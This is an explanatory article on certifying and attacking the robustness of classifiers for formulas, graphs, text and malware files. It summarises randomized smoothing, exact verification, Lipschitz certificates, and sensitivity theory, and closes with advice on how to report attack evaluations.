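Three quarters of the nodes with a known count flip after one or two deletions. More than half of all nodes are robust, but a node has only two incoming edges on average, so for many nodes there is little to delete. An attacker who could also add edges might flip many of the robust nodes.

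According to Liu and colleagues, GNNev's one remaining advantage over Roblight is that solvers of the type it uses can produce a record of the proof that other software can check. Such checks matter because verifiers have bugs. Lu and colleagues chose not to run one version of an earlier tool, SCIP-MPNN, because it could report that no attack existed when one did.

Exact verification is unlikely to scale to large networks in general, because Lu and colleagues prove that a well-known hard problem can be turned into a verification task. Suppose a node's four incoming edges carry the values 3, 5, 8 and −11, and the network gives one answer if they add up to zero and another if they don't. An attacker who may delete up to three edges can flip the answer only if some of the numbers 3, 5 and 8 add up to 11. Since 3 and 8 do, deleting the edge with value 5 flips the answer. With hundreds of large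 numbers, no known method can always determine quickly whether such a combination exists. Lu and colleagues know of no exact results for networks with more than four layers or more than 32 numbers per node in each hidden layer.

Another option is to choose a classifier that is easy to verify. In 2019, Bojchevski and Günnemann published the first certificates for changes to a graph's edges. They used a network that scores each node separately and then averages the scores along random walks through the graph. If edits are limited at each node but not in total, one worst-case graph per pair of classes is enough to determine exactly whether each node's prediction can be flipped. With seven classes, finding these graphs takes at most 49 runs for the whole graph.

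### A certificate from a vote

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier around the original and verifies the new one instead. The new classifier makes many randomly altered copies of the input, runs the original on each and outputs the most common answer. In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) alter each copy by hiding all but a few randomly chosen components, which they call ablation.

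Suppose an input has n components and each copy keeps m of them. An attacker edits Δ components. Now pick the same m positions in the original and in the edited input. If none of the edited components is among them, the two copies are identical, so the classifier gives both the same answer. The answers can differ only when the kept part includes an edit, which happens with probability

q = 1 − C(n − Δ, m) / C(n, m)

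where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m components out of n. The share of votes for any class can therefore change by at most q. If the leading class has more than ½ + q of the votes, it still has a majority after any Δ edits.

If 100 of 1,000 components are kept at random, the chance that they include neither of two edited components is (900/1,000) × (899/999) = 0.81. The chance q that they include at least one is therefore 0.19, so two edits cannot flip a prediction that wins more than 69% of the vote (50% + 19%).

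| Edits | Chance that the kept part includes an edit | Vote needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 19.0% | 69.0% |
| 3 | 27.1% | 77.1% |
| 4 | 34.4% | 84.4% |
| 5 | 41.0% | 91.0% |
| 6 | 46.9% | 96.9% |
| 7 | 52.3% | 102.3% |

At this setting, even a unanimous vote cannot certify seven edits. Keeping fewer components raises the maximum number of certifiable edits. A unanimous vote certifies 13 edits with 50 components kept and 66 with 10 kept, but with only 10, the classifier has to identify the input's class from 1% of its components.

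The vote share is how often the classifier gives the same answer across randomly damaged copies of the input. This tolerance of random damage yields a guarantee against chosen edits because an attacker cannot control what each copy keeps. The guarantee covers only the vote, not the classifier on its own. NeuroSAT, for example, tolerated random edits to 5% of the literals, but an attacker could often flip its prediction with one or two edits.

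Running the classifier on every possible copy is impractical, so the evaluator estimates the vote from a sample. If 7,300 of 10,000 copies agree, the true share is at least 72% with 95% confidence, which is enough to certify two edits. If 73 of 100 agree, the lower limit is only about 65%, which is enough to certify one. Levine and Feizi used 10,000 copies and 95% confidence, so each of their certificates has up to a 5% chance of relying on a lower limit that is above the true share.

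### What the vote costs in accuracy

The next table gives Levine and Feizi's results on three image collections, at the settings with the highest median certificates. Changing a pixel in any way counts as one edit. The unprotected accuracies come from comparable networks without the vote.

| Images | Pixels kept | Accuracy, unprotected | Accuracy, with the vote | Median certified edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
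| MNIST (digits) | 45 of 784 | 99.1% | 96.7% | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 93.0% | 78.3% | 7 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 76.2% | 61.0% | 16 |

Digits are recognisable from a few scattered pixels, so the vote lowers accuracy only slightly on them, compared with about fifteen points on the other two collections. Hiding more pixels doesn't always certify more edits. On MNIST, keeping 100 pixels certifies a median of four edits, keeping 45 certifies eight, and keeping 15 certifies none, because with so few pixels the classifier is wrong on too many copies to reach a large majority.

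Marking the missing pixels in the classifier's input also helps. A concurrent method replaced them with random values, so the classifier couldn't distinguish real pixels from noise, and the method's median certificate on MNIST was four edits instead of eight.

Levine and Feizi also attacked their MNIST classifier, and the median successful attack changed 31 pixels. The typical minimum edit count is therefore between 9 and about 31. The upper end is slightly uncertain because they counted an attack as successful when the vote became too close to call, and flipping the prediction might take a few more pixels.

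### Why formulas need something else

Hiding part of a picture of a 7 leaves a picture of a 7. Hiding part of a formula can leave a formula with a different answer. For example, this formula is satisfiable, with v₂ true:

(v₁ ∨ v₂) ∧ (¬v₁ ∨ v₂)

Deleting v₂ from both clauses leaves (v₁) ∧ (¬v₁), which has no solution. So even if a classifier labels every reduced copy correctly, the vote over those copies could give the wrong answer for the original formula. Deleting whole clauses can instead make an unsatisfiable formula satisfiable, and choosing the right kind of deletion requires already knowing whether the original is satisfiable.

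Marking the hidden cells of the formula's table, as Levine and Feizi mark missing pixels, would let a network predict the original formula's label from the visible cells. But the certificate covers every change to a given number of cells, including changes that alter the correct label. Huang and colleagues point out the same problem for text in their RS-Del paper. "He loves cat" and "He hates cat" are each one word away from "He likes cat", so a one-word certificate for "He likes cat" guarantees both the same label, which must be wrong for at least one of them.

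The two formulas in each NeuroSAT training pair differ in only two cells, but one is satisfiable and the other is not. Certifying a correct prediction against two edits on one formula therefore guarantees a mistake on the other. If each copy keeps 10% of the cells, even one edit cannot be certified correctly on both formulas. That would require more than 60% of the votes to be "satisfiable" on one and less than 40% on the other, but changing two cells can shift the vote by at most 19 percentage points.

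Exact verification avoids this difficulty because it can treat a sound edit rule as another constraint. But NeuroSAT, which runs for 26 rounds with 128 numbers per literal, is far too large for current tools, which can manage only four layers and 32 numbers.

### Certificates for insertions and deletions

The ablation argument assumes that the edited input has the same positions as the original. An inserted byte breaks this assumption because it shifts everything after it. RS-Del, Huang and colleagues' method for malware detection, avoids this problem by deleting each byte of the file at random with probability p and closing the gaps. If an inserted byte is among those deleted, the shift it caused disappears too. The same deletions also protect against substituted and deleted bytes, so the method doesn't need to make random insertions or substitutions.

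The calculation resembles the one for ablation. All of r edited bytes disappear with probability pʳ, so r edits are safe if

vote share − (1 − pʳ) ≥ ½

Certifying many edits requires a very high p. The next table gives the results on Sleipnir2, a collection of Windows programs. The last column gives the most edits that the formula can certify when the vote is unanimous.

| Bytes deleted from each copy | Accuracy | Median certified edits | Ceiling |
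|---|---|---|---|
| None (no vote) | 98.9% | – | – |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
| 95% | 97.8% | 13 | 13 |
| 97% | 97.4% | 22 | 22 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |

The median is at or just below the ceiling in every row, so the vote is almost unanimous for at least half of the files. The certificate for these files depends almost entirely on the formula rather than the classifier, and their true minimum edit counts could be much higher.

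Remarkably, the detector still works with 99.5% of the bytes deleted, though this probably depends on the data. On a second dataset, VTFeed, deleting 99% of the bytes reduced accuracy from 98.9% to 86.9%.

At the 99.5% setting, 137 bytes is about 0.06% of a typical file, but that few bytes can still matter in malware detection. Huang and colleagues ran a widely used set of hand-written detection rules and found that 83% of the matches were triggered by fewer than 128 bytes, so an attacker could evade most of the rules with fewer than 128 edits. RS-Del's certified accuracy at 128 edits was 91%. However, four of the six published attacks the team tried made far more edits than the certificates cover.

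Attackers want malware to pass as harmless and have little reason to make harmless files look malicious. The detector can therefore flag a file even when only a minority of the copies look malicious. Lowering the threshold in this way raised the median certificate for malware to as many as 582 bytes without reducing accuracy. If the threshold replaces ½ in the formula above, 582 bytes corresponds to flagging a file when roughly one copy in twenty looks malicious.

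### Certified character edits

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) certifies text classifiers without using random copies. Its method, LipsLev, calculates the most that inserting, deleting or replacing one character can change the classification margin, a number called a Lipschitz constant. If the margin is 2.7 and one edit can change it by at most 1, two edits cannot flip the prediction. LipsLev finds the constant by multiplying together the most that each layer can amplify a change, so a certificate takes a single run of the classifier and has no sampling error.

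For ordinarily trained classifiers, the constant is too large to be useful. On the film-review dataset SST-2, it ranged from 129 to 2,850, depending on how the method measures the size of a change, and LipsLev certified nothing. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide each layer's output by its own constant during training, which keeps the classifier's overall constant at 1 or below. This reduced accuracy from 86–89% to 63–67%, compared with 55.7% for always giving the more common answer.

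They also measured both the lower and upper bounds on accuracy under edits. For one edit, they found the exact accuracy by running the classifier on every possible edited text, up to 85,686 for a single news item. The attack is Charmer, a character-level search from the same research group. All figures are accuracies for one of the three versions of the classifier they trained on each dataset.

| Dataset | No edits | One edit: certified | One edit: exact | One edit: attack | Two edits: certified | Two edits: attack |
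|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 74.8% | 38.8% | 62.1% | 62.2% | 13.9% | 46.5% |
| SST-2 | 69.7% | 18.7% | 45.2% | 45.3% | 1.8% | 26.1% |
| IMDB | 69.6% | 28.7% | 61.0% | 61.2% | 6.8% | 52.2% |
| Fake-News | 98.0% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 75.3% | 79.3% |

At one edit, the attack's estimate of the true accuracy is almost exact, so nearly all of the gap comes from the proof. At two edits, the exhaustive check takes too long, and the true accuracy on AG-News could be anywhere from 13.9% to 46.5%. Charmer's accuracy at one edit suggests that the true figure is closer to 46.5%, but a search that adds one edit at a time can miss effective combinations of two. The Fake-News range is narrow but is based on only 50 articles.

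LipsLev's main advantage is speed. On AG-News it took about 0.01 seconds per text, compared with 29 seconds for the exhaustive check of a single edit.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a 2026 review, includes LipsLev in its discussion of certified robustness for language models. But the classifiers in the LipsLev experiments had a single convolutional layer, which combines each character with its near neighbours. Modern language models are transformers, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues give three reasons why the method doesn't yet extend to them. Standard transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant. They also read tokens instead of characters, so a proof would need a limit on how much one changed character can alter the tokens. Transformers that read single characters would avoid this problem, but they perform poorly on character-level classification.

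## What a small edit count says about the classifier

A small minimum edit count shows that a classifier makes errors close to inputs it gets right, but it doesn't show why. Geisler and colleagues suggest that NeuroSAT may be fragile because its training formulas cover only an easier part of the problem, because it relies on superficial features of those formulas, or because it can't represent the correct function. Research on transformers suggests another possible reason, which is that single edits may change the correct answer, while training favours functions whose outputs change less often.

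| Possible cause | What it predicts | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow training data, with shortcuts | Accuracy also drops on unedited inputs from another source | Retrain the same network on broader data |
| A network that can't represent the correct function | Some errors remain whatever the training data | Attack a network that provably can represent it |
| A sensitive function, and training that favours less sensitive ones | The classifier often keeps its answer when the correct answer changes | Compare edits that change the correct answer with edits that don't |

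These causes can also occur together.

### Training data from the easier part of the problem

Researchers often get labelled data for hard problems from a program that generates each input with its correct label. *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* (Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster, 2020) proves that, under a common assumption, no polynomial-time program of this kind can cover all of an NP-hard problem such as SAT.

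The proof uses the random choices the program makes while building a formula. Anyone with a record of those choices can rerun the program and check that it outputs the same formula and label, so the record is a short proof that the label is correct. Satisfiable formulas always have a short proof, because a solution is one. But most researchers believe that some unsatisfiable formulas have no short proof, an assumption known as NP ≠ coNP. If they are right, a fast generator can't produce those formulas with their labels. Classifying only the formulas it does produce is also easier, because under the same assumption that task isn't NP-hard.

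The theorem applies directly to generators that plant a solution or a contradiction, such as the one Gal and colleagues built for large formulas. It doesn't strictly apply to NeuroSAT's training data, because that generator runs a conventional solver after adding each clause. Geisler and colleagues argue that a sparse enough sample has the same problems, since a fast generator could also have produced it. They trained on 50,000 formulas, a tiny fraction of those possible with 40 variables. The extension is plausible, but the theorem is about what happens as formulas grow and sets no limit at 40 variables.

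Yehuda and colleagues show the practical danger with a database problem, deciding whether one query's results always contain another's. They labelled a small set of query pairs with a theorem prover, then generated 99 more from each pair using rewrites that preserve the label. After training on 15 million pairs, their networks were 94.2% accurate on new pairs made the same way. Accuracy was lower on the complete set of 537 million pairs in which each query has two conditions, although always answering "no" would score above 90% there. It was lower still on 250,000 pairs of long queries, but their lengths were at the top of the training range or slightly beyond it, which may explain part of this further drop.

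The same paper constructs an extreme problem in which the first bit of the input gives the correct answer on almost every long example that a fast generator can produce. A classifier that reads only this bit would score nearly 100% on generated test data while failing on the rest of the problem. But flipping the first bit of such an example also flips the correct answer, so the classifier stays right. A shortcut reduces the edit count only if permitted edits can make it disagree with the correct answer.

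NeuroSAT's results give the training-data explanation some support. Fine-tuning on attacked formulas slightly improved the network's accuracy under attack, but training on 10% more formulas from the same generator did not.

### Functions the network cannot represent

Some errors are built into a network's design. Take six variables and require certain pairs of them to have different values. For v₁ and v₂, two clauses express this:

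(v₁ ∨ v₂) ∧ (¬v₁ ∨ ¬v₂)

If the pairs form a ring of six, alternating true and false around the ring satisfies the formula. If they form two separate rings of three, the formula has no solution, because three variables can't all differ with only two values.

Both formulas have twelve clauses of two literals, and every literal occurs in exactly two clauses. NeuroSAT starts all literals in the same state and all clauses in the same state, so every literal here receives the same messages in every round. The two formulas therefore produce the same average vote, and NeuroSAT must get one of them wrong, however it is trained.

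Random formulas are rarely this symmetrical. Li and colleagues also reached 96% accuracy with the same architecture, so the architecture doesn't explain most of the errors that Geisler and colleagues' copy makes on unedited formulas. It could still contribute to errors on edited ones.

*Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (Campi, Gosch et al., 2023) tests this explanation on counting small patterns in graphs, a task with exact answers. Ordinary message-passing networks provably can't count patterns of three or more nodes, so the paper uses two more expressive designs: PPGN, which in theory can count three-node patterns, and I²-GNN, which can also count four-node patterns. If limited expressive power were the only problem, these networks should withstand attacks on the patterns they can count in theory.

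They generated 5,000 graphs, each with 30 nodes in three communities, and used 30% of them for training. They trained each design five times from different random starting weights, then attacked 100 correctly counted test graphs per network. The budgets were 1%, 5%, 10% and 25% of the average number of edges. With communities of equal size, these budgets are about 1, 4, 7 and 18 edges.

Adding or deleting an edge can change the correct count, so the attack updates it after every edit. Only patterns containing both ends of the edge can change, and these all lie close to either end. The update therefore needs to recount only a small region:

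new count = old count + count in the region after the edit − count in the region before

An attack succeeded if the prediction rounded to the correct count before the edits and to a wrong one afterwards, and if the error more than doubled. The scores below summarise success across the budgets, where 0 means no attack succeeded and 1 means all did, even at the smallest budget. A chordal cycle is a ring of four nodes with one diagonal. The last column shows the scores when the edits from the "any edits" column are applied to networks of the same design with different starting weights.

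| Network and pattern | Covered by the guarantee | Any edits | Edits that keep the count | Edits made for another copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPGN, triangle | Yes | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| PPGN, ring of four | No | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| PPGN, chordal cycle | No | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| I²-GNN, triangle | Yes | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| I²-GNN, ring of four | Yes | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| I²-GNN, chordal cycle | Yes | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.46 |

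PPGN's high scores on four-node patterns may reflect limits on what it can represent. I²-GNN is expressive enough in theory to count four-node rings, but attacks on those counts usually succeeded, so expressive power alone did not make the trained network robust.

The guarantee, though, is only that for any two graphs with different counts, some choice of weights gives them different outputs. A single choice of weights may not count correctly on every graph.

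A second experiment points to the training data. Campi and colleagues trained the networks on sparse 10-node graphs, where each pair of nodes had a 30% chance of an edge, and tested them on dense graphs, where the chance was 80%. I²-GNN's average error in counting four-node rings rose from 0.035 to 2.16. When they trained it on dense graphs from the start, its error on them was only 0.028, so the design could handle dense graphs when trained on them. Retraining only the final layers on dense graphs reduced the error to 0.19, still about seven times the error after full training, so the earlier layers had also failed to learn something necessary for dense graphs.

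### When the correct answer changes with a single bit

The sensitivity of a function at a string of bits is the number of single-bit flips that change its output. Its average sensitivity is the mean over all strings of the same length. Parity, which records whether the number of ones is even or odd, changes with every flip, so *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) describes it as, in a sense, the most sensitive function of bits. Majority, which records whether ones outnumber zeros, changes with a flip only when the counts are nearly equal.

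| Function | Average sensitivity, 3 bits | Average sensitivity, 101 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 3 | 101 |
| Majority | 1.5 | about 8 |
| Value of the first bit | 1 | 1 |

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that a transformer computing a highly sensitive function is itself fragile, because tiny random changes to its parameters greatly change its outputs. For a wide enough transformer with outputs of +1 and −1, and for long enough strings of n bits, the expected squared change is at least roughly

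average sensitivity / n

For parity this is 1, the same as the squared error of a network that always outputs 0. For majority it shrinks towards zero as the strings get longer. Hahn and Rofin argue that solutions as isolated as the one for parity are hard to find through training.

Transformers trained on random functions of 10 bits learned functions that were less sensitive than the true ones. The training sets contained 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings, and the difference was greater with the smaller sets.

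Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, looked at the sensitivity of individual strings instead of average sensitivity. In their main setting, a randomly initialised transformer almost surely computes a function with many low-sensitivity strings, once the inputs are long enough. Parity has no such strings, and the first-bit function has none with a sensitivity of zero, because flipping the first bit always changes its output. Kövér and colleagues conclude that transformers can't learn either function for long enough inputs. But Hahn and Rofin note that transformers learn the first-bit function well in practice, so we may learn little from the theorem about inputs of ordinary length.

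A classifier that is less sensitive than the correct function tends to keep its answer after edits that change the correct one, which is called over-robustness. In the attack on satisfiable formulas, NeuroSAT made the opposite mistake, changing its answer when the correct one stayed the same. A preference for low sensitivity doesn't directly explain this. It may contribute indirectly, since a network that only approximates a sensitive function may make errors on inputs a few edits away from ones it classifies correctly. The theorems are also about transformers, and NeuroSAT isn't one.

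The counting experiment allows a rough test of this explanation. I²-GNN's score for chordal cycles was 0.72 when edits could change the correct count and 0.41 when they couldn't. Some of the failures may therefore occur because the model's output doesn't adjust correctly when the count changes. However, the count-preserving rule also leaves the attacker only about 244 of the 435 possible single edits.

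Training on randomly edited inputs can make a classifier less sensitive than it should be. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" only when three particular bits are all 1, and each bit in the training data has a 25% chance of being flipped after labelling. When a training string shows three ones, the chance that all three were originally ones is 0.75³, or 42%. Always answering "no" is therefore right more often on the noisy data than applying the correct rule (87.5% versus 85.5%).

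*Trapped by simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of failure in practice. On random functions of a few bits, transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy strings but typically failed on clean ones. They did better on parity of a few bits and on majority of an odd number of bits, where the correct function is also the best predictor for noisy strings. A developer who adds random edits to the training data and keeps the old labels could cause the same failure if some of those edits change the correct answer.

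Breaking a task into steps can remove the difficulty. A network that computes parity one bit at a time only has to combine the next bit with the parity so far, so the sensitivity of each step stays small however long the string is. Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer to write out these intermediate results, and its solutions were no longer fragile even at around 300 bits. If high sensitivity is why an edit count is small, training the network to produce intermediate steps should raise the count.

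### Why accuracy and robustness need not conflict

Geisler and colleagues support their claim that a solver needn't trade accuracy for robustness under sound edit rules by comparing two quantities:

R(f) = expected loss on an unedited formula

R_adv(f) = expected loss after the worst permitted edits, using the edited formula's correct label

Making no edits is always permitted, so R_adv can't be smaller than R. A classifier with R_adv = 0 therefore also has R = 0, and a perfect solver achieves both.

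The argument assumes that the available networks include a perfect solver. NeuroSAT's design doesn't allow one, because no choice of weights makes it right on both of the ring formulas above. The assumption is even stronger for formulas of unlimited size, where it would imply P = NP, because a fixed network that runs for a fixed number of rounds takes only polynomial time. For formulas of up to 40 variables, a large enough network could in principle store all the answers.

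Without a perfect solver, accuracy and robustness can conflict again, because a network with few but scattered errors may be easier to attack than a less accurate one whose errors are close together.

### How many examples robust learning needs

The argument also assumes enough computation to find the perfect solver and doesn't address how much training data that takes. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) studies the data requirement for monotone conjunctions, very simple rules that output "yes" when every variable on some list is 1. The attacker may flip up to ρ of the n bits, and the learned classifier fails if its output differs from the correct rule's on any string the attacker can reach. The correct rule never fails under this definition, so here too accuracy and robustness don't conflict.

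When the training strings are uniformly random, the number of examples needed grows only as a fixed power of n, provided the flip budget grows no faster than log n. If the budget grows faster, no learning algorithm can succeed with that few examples. In *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, Gourdeau (2023) proved a lower bound on the number of examples that grows as 2^ρ, where ρ is the number of flips allowed, so each extra flip doubles the bound.

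For example, suppose two candidate rules each require 40 variables to be 1, with no variables in common. A random string satisfies a given rule about once in a trillion draws, so a million training examples will almost certainly all be labelled "no", and the learner can't tell which rule is correct. Always answering "no" is then almost perfectly accurate. But a random string has about half of each rule's variables set to 1, and an attacker with 20 flips can often set the rest. The attacker can change 81% of strings into ones on which the two rules disagree. Any answer a classifier gives on such a string is wrong under one of the rules, so under at least one of them the classifier fails under attack on at least 40% of inputs.

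High sensitivity alone doesn't make robust learning impossible. Parity is highly sensitive and transformers struggle to learn it, but it is easy to learn robustly with a suitable algorithm. Gourdeau shows that an algorithm can learn the parity of an unknown set of bits exactly from random examples, after which no number of flips causes an error.

If the training data can come from any distribution, almost no kind of rule can be learned in a way that withstands even one flipped bit. In the simplest form of the shortcut problem, the first two bits are always equal in the training data. A learner can't tell from any number of examples whether the label follows the first bit or the second, but flipping either one makes the two rules disagree.

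Asking for the correct labels of strings near the training examples doesn't remove the 2^ρ growth for conjunctions. It does help if the learner can ask whether its classifier is correct everywhere within the attacker's reach and receive a counterexample if it isn't. Adversarial training approximates this by using an attack to search for counterexamples, though the attack may miss some. The search should cover the attacker's full budget, since Gourdeau proved that a smaller radius isn't enough for many kinds of rule when the distribution is unrestricted. But when fine-tuning NeuroSAT, Geisler and colleagues had to reduce the budget for satisfiable formulas from 5% to 1% because stronger edits harmed the network.

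The results show that a robust classifier can exist but be impractical to learn from examples. However, log n doesn't predict NeuroSAT's edit count, because SAT is far more complicated than a conjunction and formulas aren't uniformly random strings.

### How common the errors are, and who could find them

A minimum edit count of two doesn't show how many of the roughly 128 million possible pairs of edits to a 40-variable formula cause an error. If only one pair does, random sampling will almost never find it, but if ten million do, about one random pair in 13 will cause an error. A random baseline can distinguish these cases, although changes in real use aren't uniformly random. An engineer revising a circuit design, for example, may change many related clauses together.

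The count also doesn't show whether an attacker without the white-box access that Geisler and colleagues had could find the edits. Such an attacker could find edits that fool a stand-in model and try them on the target. In the counting experiment, this would work much better for some patterns than for others. For four-node rings, edits made for one copy of I²-GNN scored 0.88 on that copy and 0.63 on other copies. For chordal cycles with the count held fixed, the score fell from 0.41 to about 0.10. The copies also shared the same design and training data, an advantage many attackers wouldn't have.

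### Searching for hard instances and training on them

Ordinary generators may miss difficult inputs, so *Hard Instances on Demand* (Fravel, Koutecký and Tsitsei, 2026) proposes that papers on algorithms routinely report the hardest instances that a search with a fixed budget can find. Its experiments tested conventional exact solvers and used only running time to guide the search. The hardest SAT formula found was 26 times harder for a group of three solvers than the hardest from equally many random draws. "Hard" here means slow to solve, because these solvers still give the right answer, whereas a learned classifier may be wrong. The experiments still show that a search can find unusual inputs without access to a solver's internals, though the final searches used 100,000 evaluations each.

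In *Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) generate hard instances for learned solvers and then train the solvers on them. The solvers handle routing and packing problems with several goals. The attack uses gradients to change a problem's inputs, such as the positions of cities, so that the solver does worse for a particular balance between the goals. For problems with two goals, this produced 10,100 hard instances, which they mixed with ordinary ones for further training. The retrained solvers did better both on hard instances and on instances from other distributions, as the training-data explanation predicts.

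These solvers use reinforcement learning, which scores each proposed solution and needs no correct labels. Yehuda and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't limit such methods, because it applies only to generators that supply labels. But Liu and colleagues keep the changed inputs within a valid range without limiting their distance from the original, so the improvement doesn't show how many small edits the retrained solvers can withstand.

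## Reporting a budget so that others can use it

Two teams can run the same attack on the same type of network, with the same edit budget, and get very different success rates because they attacked different nodes or configured the network differently. Ngo and colleagues measured how much such choices matter for graph networks. Their benchmark used 354,501 training runs to choose good network settings and 98,960 to measure the attacks, for a total of 453,461.

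The study compared seven attacks on six graphs, with a budget of one to five edges per target node. Cora, Citeseer and PubMed are homophilous citation graphs, where most edges join nodes of the same class. Chameleon and Squirrel are heterophilous networks of Wikipedia pages, where edges often join different classes. The sixth is a citation graph with 169,343 nodes, on which only three of the attacks finished within 120 hours. Each smaller graph had five data splits, with each classifier trained three times per split and 50 nodes targeted each time, so a typical misclassification rate is an average over 750 attacks.

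The best attack depended heavily on the graph. On undefended networks, Nettack had the best average rank on the citation graphs and the second worst on the Wikipedia graphs. With a budget of one edge on Squirrel, Nettack made an ordinary GCN misclassify 1.9% of the targets, while PR-BCD reached 69.9%, so an evaluator who tried only Nettack would have called that network robust.

### Which nodes the attacker targets

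Many studies follow Nettack's original choice of 40 targets: the ten nodes with the largest classification margins, the ten with the smallest, and 20 chosen at random. Since most nodes have few edges, this choice includes few high-degree nodes. Ngo and colleagues instead took ten nodes from each of five groups: highest degree, lowest degree, largest margin, smallest margin and random.

High-degree nodes were much harder to flip. In poisoning attacks on the citation graphs, undefended networks misclassified them only 5–28% of the time. The next table shows a similar pattern for evasion, with results averaged over four undefended networks and the three strongest attacks.

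| Node's degree | Misclassified, Cora | Misclassified, Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 84% |
| 3 | 79% | 71% |
| 5 | 61% | 47% |
| 8 | 50% | 26% |
| 12 | 47% | 19% |
| 14 | 6% | 0% |

The original table doesn't give the budget, so readers can't tell whether the 88% refers to one edge, five edges or an average. Part of the pattern probably comes from using the same edit count for nodes of every degree.

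Including degree among the selection criteria lowered the measured misclassification rate by an average of 9.8 percentage points. The drop was 27 points for the PGD attack with a three-edge budget on a GCN for PubMed. Ngo and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations overstated how fragile graph networks are.

But their own selection isn't representative either, because a fifth of the targets are the highest-degree nodes in the graph. Suppose an attack flips 10% of such nodes and 60% of all others. The average flip rate is 50% if the highest-degree nodes make up a fifth of the targets, but 59.5% if they make up 1%. Reporting each group separately lets readers apply the weights that suit their graph.

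### How the attacked network was tuned

Many studies attack a network with fixed settings, such as its number of layers and learning rate. Ngo and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best accuracy on unedited validation data, as a developer would. For the GCN, they compared 2,187 combinations of settings for each split.

Tuning made some networks easier to attack and others harder. When the SGA attack poisoned the training graph, a tuned GIN network misclassified about 15 percentage points more of the targets on Cora and Citeseer than the fixed version did. On PubMed, tuning GraphSAGE reduced its misclassification rate under a five-edge Nettack poisoning attack by 18.5 points. The average absolute change was 5.2 points. Differences between attacks can be smaller than that, as in one-edge evasion attacks on the GCN for Cora, where five of the seven attacks scored between 26.3% and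 29.6%.

### A simple attack that beat complex ones

Ngo and colleagues also introduced a fast baseline, L¹D-RND, which needs no trained network. It decides at random whether to add or delete an edge. To add one, it draws a random sample of nodes that aren't connected to the target and links the target to the one with the highest degree. To delete one, it samples the target's original neighbours and cuts the edge to the one with the highest influence score, which it computes from the features of that neighbour and the nodes around it. Attacking 50 PubMed targets with one edge each took under two seconds, compared with more than an hour for PGD.

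L¹D-RND caused the highest misclassification rate against defended networks on the homophilous graphs in 19 of 45 evasion settings and 18 of 45 poisoning settings. Most of these settings probably used the GRAND defence, since L¹D-RND was the strongest attack on GRAND in 26 of 30 settings. Against undefended networks on the same graphs, L¹D-RND had the worst average rank of the seven attacks.

Despite its name, L¹D-RND does not choose edges uniformly at random. With three edges on Cora, it made GRAND misclassify 71.1% of the targets, compared with 40.7% for uniformly random edits. Against GNNGuard on Citeseer, uniformly random edits did slightly better, at 11.1% compared with 9.6%. Describing both methods only as "random edits" would hide the 30-point difference against GRAND.

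These wins don't show that the defences resist sophisticated attackers. Most of the other attacks computed their edits on an undefended stand-in network, so they may have failed because they ignored the defence. Ngo and colleagues tested an attack adapted to the defence only for PR-BCD against two defences, and they describe the differences as marginal. But with two edges on Cora, the adapted version made the defence RobustGCN misclassify 49.3% of the targets, while the unadapted version reached 58.0%. An attacker who knows the defence can always reuse the unadapted edits, so the adapted search must have missed edits that work. (One caption reverses the two labels. If that caption is right, adapting the attack added almost nine points, which is hardly marginal.)

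### What readers need to know

Much of the standard advice on evaluating attacks comes from research on images. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), an early checklist for testing defences, recommends reporting a precise description of the attacker, a curve of accuracy against budget and full details of the attack. These recommendations apply equally to formulas, graphs and texts. Image studies usually assume that a small change keeps the label correct, so studies of structured inputs also need evidence that their edits do so. Carlini and colleagues warn against following the checklist mechanically, since an ineffective defence could satisfy every item.

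The evaluator should define each permitted edit exactly and explain how the correct label of an edited input is known. If people checked the labels, the evaluator should report how many inputs they checked and what share failed. Printing some edited inputs also helps. Geisler and colleagues print a four-variable formula before and after an attack that reduced NeuroSAT's confidence in "satisfiable" from 100% to 0.59%, so readers can check that the edited formula still has a solution.

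Readers need the perturbation budget as both a number of edits and a share of the input size, along with the range of input sizes and the rounding rule. Without these, they can't tell whether a budget of 0.2% means two edits, one or none.

The full curve should start at a budget of zero and include the inputs that the classifier already gets wrong. On Chameleon, every attack on GNNGuard had a misclassification rate of exactly 0%, because the defence had deleted every edge in the graph. That rate covers only targets the network classified correctly before the attack, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the network lost by ignoring the graph. Carlini and colleagues recommend extending the curve until every attack succeeds. Where the edit rule makes that impossible, the evaluator should say so and state the largest budget tested.

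The median and quartiles of the minimum edit counts describe the typical input and the spread, but the evaluator has to include failed attacks when computing them. Suppose an attack limited to ten edits flips 60 of 100 correct predictions, using three edits on average for those 60. If the evaluator records the 40 failures as "not found within ten", the median over all 100 inputs might be six edits, and the upper quartile is "not found within ten".

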